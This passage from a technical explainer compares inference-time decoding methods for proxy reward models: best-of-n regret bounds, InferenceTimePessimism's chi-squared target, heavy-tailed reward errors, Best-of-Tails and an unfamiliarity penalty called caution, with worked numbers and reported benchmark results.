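A small C means good coverage. If π* always returns the same response, C is 1 divided by that response's reference probability. If π* samples from all correct answers in proportion to their reference probabilities, C is 1 divided by the chance that a single reference sample is correct. Regret is again the decoder's shortfall in expected true reward, here relative to π*.

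#### A limit for every method

Huang and colleagues prove that no method that samples from the reference model and scores the results can guarantee a small regret when coverage is poor. For any such method and any C of at least 16 that is possible under the reference model, there are true and proxy rewards for which

$$\text{regret}\ \ge\ \frac14\sqrt{C\,\varepsilon^2}$$

A proxy's average error can be small even when its error on rare responses is large. Suppose the proxy is wrong by d on a group of responses with total probability 1/C and right everywhere else. Its mean squared error is then d²/C, so if that error is at most ε², d can be as large as ε√C. With ε = 0.01 and C = 2,500, the proxy could be wrong by 0.5 on the responses that matter. Drawing more samples doesn't help, because they carry no information about the true reward.

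This is a worst case, and a real reward model's errors may be distributed in a less harmful way. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that mean squared error may not be the tightest measure of a proxy's quality.

#### The best n for best-of-n

For rewards between 0 and R, and once n is at least of order C log(R/ε), their bound for best-of-n is

$$\text{regret}\ \lesssim\ R\,\frac{C\log(R/\varepsilon)}{n}+\sqrt{n\,\varepsilon^2}$$

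The sign ≲ means the bound holds up to a constant factor. The first term is the loss from drawing too few responses to find a good one, and the second is the loss from proxy errors. Best-of-n returns any given response with at most n times its probability in a single draw, so the mean squared error on the responses it returns is at most nε², and the average error is at most √n·ε.

Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, the proxy's typical error ε is 0.01, and C is 10. If the hidden constants are all 1, the bound gives these values.

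| n | Too few draws | Proxy errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.46 | 0.10 | 0.56 |
| 440 | 0.10 | 0.21 | 0.31 |
| 1,000 | 0.05 | 0.32 | 0.36 |
| 10,000 | 0.005 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The best n is about 440. Halving the error to 0.005 would raise the best n to about 770 and lower the total to 0.21. In general, the best n grows roughly as (C/ε)^(2/3), so a more accurate proxy justifies more search. Worse coverage also raises the best n, but it weakens the guarantee. With C = 100 and the original error, the best n is about 2,000 and the total is 0.68.

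These totals are upper limits, so the actual loss may be smaller. They also depend heavily on the measure of coverage. A stricter measure takes the largest value of π*(y)/p(y) instead of the average. If this maximum is also 10, another of Huang and colleagues' theorems replaces the first term with e^(−n/10). The best n is then about 50 instead of 440, and the total is 0.08. The formulas show whether to raise or lower n when the proxy or the reference model changes, but they are a poor way to calculate n itself.

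Best-of-n can actually incur the loss in the second term. For any sufficiently large n, Huang and colleagues construct a case with good coverage where best-of-n has regret of at least about √(nε²), ignoring logarithmic factors. In a simplified version, the proxy overrates a group of responses with total probability 1/n. The error on this group can be ε√n, and best-of-n draws at least one of its members about 63% of the time. With ε = 0.01 and n = 2,500, the proxy overrates them by 0.5, and the expected loss can be about 0.32.

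The worst case is different for each n. For any one overrated group, the loss grows with n until best-of-n almost always returns a member of that group, then levels off. So the result shows that no large n is safe for all reward models with the same average error, not that true reward keeps falling for a given reward model.

Huang and colleagues also show that tuning n can't fully solve the problem. In the worst case, even with good coverage, best-of-n has regret of order ε^(2/3) at every n, while the lower limit for all methods is proportional to ε, which is much smaller when ε is small. The gap arises because best-of-n can find rarer good responses only by increasing n, which also raises the risk of picking a response that the proxy overrates.

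### Drawing more samples without more pressure

Huang and colleagues' alternative, InferenceTimePessimism, uses one setting to fix the decoder's target distribution, while n determines only how closely the decoder approximates it.

The target resembles the tilted distribution, but it uses a different penalty for moving away from the reference model. It maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[\hat r(y)]-\frac{\tau}{2}\,\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,p),\qquad \chi^2(\pi\,\|\,p)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p}\left[\Big(\frac{\pi(y)}{p(y)}-1\Big)^2\right]$$

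Because chi-squared divergence penalises large increases in probability more heavily than KL divergence does, the solution multiplies each reference probability by a weight that grows in a straight line with the reward instead of exponentially:

$$\pi(y)=p(y)\,\max\Big\{0,\ \frac{\hat r(y)-\lambda}{\tau}\Big\}$$

The threshold λ makes the probabilities add up to 1. A larger τ keeps the output closer to the reference model. (The paper writes β for τ, but here β always means the strength of a tilt.) The algorithm works as follows.

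1. Draw n responses from the reference model and score them with the proxy.
2. Choose λ so that the weights of these responses average 1.
3. Go through a second set of n responses in order. Accept each with probability equal to its weight divided by the largest possible weight, (R − λ)/τ.
4. Return the first response accepted. If there is none, return one more ordinary sample.

In the small tree with the overrated A c1, τ = 0.3 gives λ = 0. The acceptance probability then equals the proxy reward, which is 1 for A c1, 0.6 for B c1 and 0 for everything else. The next table compares the result with the best settings of the other methods.

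| Method | A c1 | B c1 | Other sequences | Expected true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-5 | 0.27 | 0.69 | 0.05 | 0.47 |
| Tilted distribution, β = 3.3 | 0.32 | 0.57 | 0.11 | 0.41 |
| Chi-squared target, τ = 0.3 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0 | 0.52 |
| Best-of-100 | 0.998 | 0.002 | 0 | 0.20 |

Once λ is accurate, each draw has a 30% chance of acceptance, so 20 draws are almost always enough. After that, more draws don't change the distribution, whereas with best-of-n they push it towards A c1.

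#### What the guarantee requires

Once n is at least of order (R/τ) log(R/(τε)), the bound is

$$\text{regret}\ \lesssim\ \sqrt{C\varepsilon^2}+\tau C+\frac{\varepsilon^2}{\tau}$$

The bound doesn't get worse as n grows. Its second term is the loss from staying too close to the reference model, and its third is the loss from trusting the proxy too much. With τ = ε/√C, all three terms are equal, and their total is within a constant factor of the limit that applies to every method.

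In the earlier example with ε = 0.01 and C = 10, the best τ is about 0.003 and the total is 0.09, compared with 0.31 for best-of-n. This better guarantee takes about 3,300 draws instead of 440. Some increase is unavoidable, because Huang and colleagues prove that any method needs at least about 1/ε draws to reach the optimal rate.

The best τ depends on the error and the coverage, which are usually unknown. If τ is ten times too large or too small, the total rises to 0.35, slightly more than for well-tuned best-of-n. So the method still needs tuning, but its user can choose τ once and then use as many samples as the budget allows.

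Huang and colleagues call algorithms with this property scaling-monotonic. True reward can still fall as n grows if the algorithm starts out better than the bound requires, but it can't fall below the level the bound guarantees.

Rejection sampling from the ordinary tilted distribution can take on the order of e^(βR) draws, but with chi-squared weights the number grows only in proportion to R/τ.

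#### Results on maths and science questions

In one test, Huang and colleagues compared InferenceTimePessimism with best-of-n, using 8,192 responses per question from Phi-3-Mini, a small language model. The table shows each method's percentage lift in accuracy over a single sample, with InferenceTimePessimism first. The reward models are listed by size, from 1.4 billion to 7 billion parameters.

| Task | OASST | Gemma-RM | Llama-RM | ArmoRM |
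|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.9 / −5.6 | 5.6 / 4.1 | 12.0 / 12.1 | 12.4 / 13.1 |
| MMLU, maths and chemistry | −0.7 / −5.6 | 14.3 / 7.6 | 24.5 / 25.4 | 21.1 / 16.2 |
| MATH | 3.4 / 3.3 | 18.4 / 15.4 | 41.5 / 41.7 | 26.7 / 21.7 |

The clearest difference is on GSM8K with the weakest reward model, where best-of-n did worse than a single sample and InferenceTimePessimism did not. Most of the other differences are within the margins of error, which are about 1 point on GSM8K and 4 to 6 points on the other two tasks. The comparison also favours InferenceTimePessimism, because its results are for the best τ on each task, while those for best-of-n are for a fixed n.

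Huang and colleagues suspect that the type of task explains the small differences. When an answer is either right or wrong, the average and maximum measures of coverage are equal for the best distribution, so their theory predicts that well-tuned best-of-n is already close to optimal. They expect a larger advantage when answers can be partly right, as with written proofs, but they did not test this.

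### Why a limit on KL divergence may not protect true reward

The choice of penalty matters most when a proxy's errors can be very large. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) writes the proxy reward as the true reward plus an error and examines how often very large errors occur. It calls a distribution heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding t shrinks more slowly than any exponential in t. This includes distributions where the chance shrinks like 1/t³, but not the normal distribution, which is light-tailed.

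Suppose the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the reference model, for example because the chance of a reward above t is 1/t³. Then some distribution provably has an average proxy reward as high as one likes and a KL divergence from the reference model as close to zero as one likes. It achieves both by returning, very rarely, a response whose proxy reward is far too high.

| Change to the distribution | Gain in average proxy reward | KL (nats) | Chi-squared |
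|---|---|---|---|
| Raise the chance of exceeding 1,000 from 10⁻⁹ to 1 in 100 | At least about 10 | 0.15 | About 100,000 |
| Raise the chance of exceeding 1,000,000 from 10⁻¹⁸ to 1 in 100,000 | At least about 10 | 0.0003 | About 100 million |

In the second row, 99,999 responses in 100,000 are as good as before, so true reward can hardly change if it is bounded. A small KL divergence and a large rise in proxy reward therefore don't show that true reward has improved. The chi-squared divergence is large here, so it reveals the change. As long as the mean squared error ε² is finite, the average error under any distribution is at most √((1 + χ²)ε²), and the guarantee for InferenceTimePessimism relies on this inequality. No such inequality holds for KL divergence.

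The theorem shows that such distributions exist but doesn't show that a decoder will find them. Because of the n-fold cap, best-of-n would need an enormous number of draws to produce the ones in the table. But a related result applies to sampling until the proxy reward passes a threshold, which behaves much like best-of-n. If the error is independent of the true reward and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the expected true reward returns to the reference model's average as the threshold rises, because extreme proxy rewards then come almost entirely from extreme errors.

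More search also keeps helping when the error is independent of the true reward and light-tailed, as in the earlier result for independent normal noise. The tilted distribution multiplies a response's probability by e^(β(V+X)), where V is the true reward and X is the error. When V and X are independent, this factor splits into e^(βV) and e^(βX), so the true reward gets the same tilt as it would under a perfect proxy. The average true reward keeps rising with β as long as the averages involved are finite.

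Real errors are unlikely to be independent, and Kwa and colleagues show how much depends on this. In their example, V follows a standard normal distribution. The proxy is exact when V is outside the range −1 to 1, and inside that range it has normal noise with a standard deviation of 2. The proxy is right on average for every value of V. Yet the highest proxy rewards come mostly from noisy responses, so strong selection can't push the expected true reward above 1 in the limit, although much better responses exist. (The paper gives the limit as 0. It is in fact 1, because among noisy responses those with V close to 1 are the most likely to reach a high proxy reward.)

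Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open reward models with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. The larger model's scores were approximately normal for 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model but harder to classify for random token strings. The researchers also searched directly for strings with very high rewards. Returning the best of these 1% of the time would take 13 nats and raise the average reward by only about 0.02. Heavy tails therefore don't seem to explain why true reward falls in experiments like Gao and colleagues', though a stronger search might still find extreme rewards. Kwa and colleagues think dependence between error and true reward is the more likely cause.

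#### Adjusting to the shape of the rewards

In *Best-of-Tails*, Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026) choose the penalty separately for each prompt. They scale proxy rewards to lie between 0 and 1 and estimate how many responses score close to the maximum, modeling the share within a distance u of it as u^(1/κ). About 32% of responses score above 0.9 at κ = 2, compared with 1% at κ = 0.5.

Hsu and colleagues call the first situation heavy-tailed and the second light-tailed. The terms mean something different in Kwa and colleagues' paper, where a bounded reward can't be heavy-tailed. When high scores are rare, the method selects aggressively, with weights close to those of the tilted distribution. When high scores are common, it moves towards the straight-line weights of InferenceTimePessimism. Hsu and colleagues report that it does better than fixed strategies on maths, multiple-choice questions and human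 preferences.

Their bound on regret explains the choice. More uneven weights raise the proxy reward, but they also multiply the effect of the proxy's average error. However, the method estimates the tail from proxy scores alone, so it would give the same estimate for two reward models with the same distribution of scores on a prompt, even if one ranked the responses correctly and the other put the top ones in the wrong order.

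### Penalising unfamiliar responses

The chi-squared penalty depends only on how far the decoder raises a response's probability, so it treats an unusual but excellent response the same as an unusual one that exploits the reward model. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, argue that this makes InferenceTimePessimism too conservative, and that it struggles to beat best-of-n with a well-chosen n. Their method, caution, lowers the scores of individual responses that look unfamiliar.

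1. Generate ordinary responses with the language model. No labels are necessary.
2. Run them through the reward model and record the internal vector from one of its layers.
3. Train a small network, the predictor, to reproduce these vectors.
4. For each new candidate, measure the squared difference between the predictor's output and the actual vector. A large difference suggests that the response is unlike those in the training set.
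5. Subtract a multiple of this difference from the proxy reward, and return the candidate with the highest result.

The method reverses an idea from reinforcement learning, where a large prediction error earns a bonus because it marks something new to explore.

Yu and colleagues generated up to 512 answers per question with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and used OASST as the proxy. They trained the predictor only on answers to GSM8K questions. Each cell gives the highest accuracy at any n, followed by the accuracy at n = 512.

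| Selection | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy reward | 79.3% / 71.5% | 11.5% / 8.5% | 17.3% / 1.7% |
| Proxy reward minus penalty | 82.6% / 81.1% | 12.3% / 10.1% | 18.5% / 11.0% |
| Penalty alone | 81.3% / 80.3% | 13.6% / 11.9% | 22.9% / 22.1% |

On GSM8K, caution almost removed the decline at large n and also raised the peak. The higher peak is the stronger result, because a smaller n would also avoid the decline. On the two harder sets, combining caution with the proxy still beat using the proxy alone, but choosing the most familiar response and ignoring the proxy worked best. The proxy was evidently so poor on those sets that giving it any weight made the results worse.

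Two examples suggest how the penalty works. For one question, the proxy ranked a long, detailed solution with the wrong result first among 1,000 answers, and the penalty moved it to 996th. For another, the penalty moved a short correct answer from 976th to first. The short answer had the required final line, which the long solution lacked, so part of the improvement may come from selecting answers in the right format rather than from better reasoning.

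The strength of the penalty made little difference within a fairly wide range. On GSM8K, accuracy at n = 512 was 80% to 81% when the penalty made up 60% to 80% of the combined score, compared with 71% for the proxy alone. What the predictor had to reproduce mattered more. When it was the output of a random network instead of the reward model's vectors, accuracy at n = 512 never exceeded 75%. A larger predictor reproduced the vectors more accurately but selected slightly worse responses. Yu and colleagues suggest that it also learned to reproduce the vectors of unusual responses, which then no longer stood out.

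Caution also provably beats best-of-n in a simplified setting with linear rewards. Its advantage grows at least as fast as √(log n), and its shortfall from the best of the n candidates becomes negligible relative to that candidate's reward. The proof relies on strong assumptions about the reward model and the predictor, so it doesn't guarantee the result for a real language model.

### What each method has to know

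The methods differ mainly in the information they need before the search begins.

| Method | Information needed in advance | Effect of more samples |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n or Best-of-Poisson, tuned with HedgeTune | True rewards for a calibration set | More optimisation pressure |
| Soft best-of-n | True rewards for a calibration set, to tune β | Output approaches the tilted distribution for that β |
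| InferenceTimePessimism | The reward's range and a τ suited to the error and coverage | Output approaches a fixed target |
| Best-of-Tails | A reward scale with a known maximum | A better estimate of the tail for each prompt |
| Caution | Ordinary responses, the reward model's internal vectors and a penalty weight | More pressure on the penalised score |

Only the first two explicitly require true rewards, but the others still need them to some extent. Huang and colleagues chose τ based on the resulting accuracy, and the best weight for caution depends on how reliable the proxy is. Another approach combines several reward models, whose weights also need calibration. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* proposes an algorithm for setting these weights and reports that it reduces reward hacking.

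None of these methods can correct for a proxy that misjudges common responses. Suppose a model gives a popular wrong answer half the time, the right answer 30% of the time and nonsense 20% of the time, and the proxy scores them 1, 0.5 and 0. Best-of-n returns the right answer with probability 0.5ⁿ − 0.2ⁿ, which is 30% for one draw, 21% for two and 12% for three. Tilting and the chi-squared penalty also lower the chance of a right answer below 30% at any setting that uses the proxy. Caution is unlikely to penalise the wrong answer, because it is the most familiar of the three.

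The right answer appears in nearly a third of samples, so poor coverage isn't the problem here. The average error is large, at ε = 0.76, so Huang and colleagues' bounds give no guarantee. A decoder with only the samples and their proxy rewards cannot detect this. HedgeTune would detect it from the true rewards in its calibration set, but the best n it could choose is 1.
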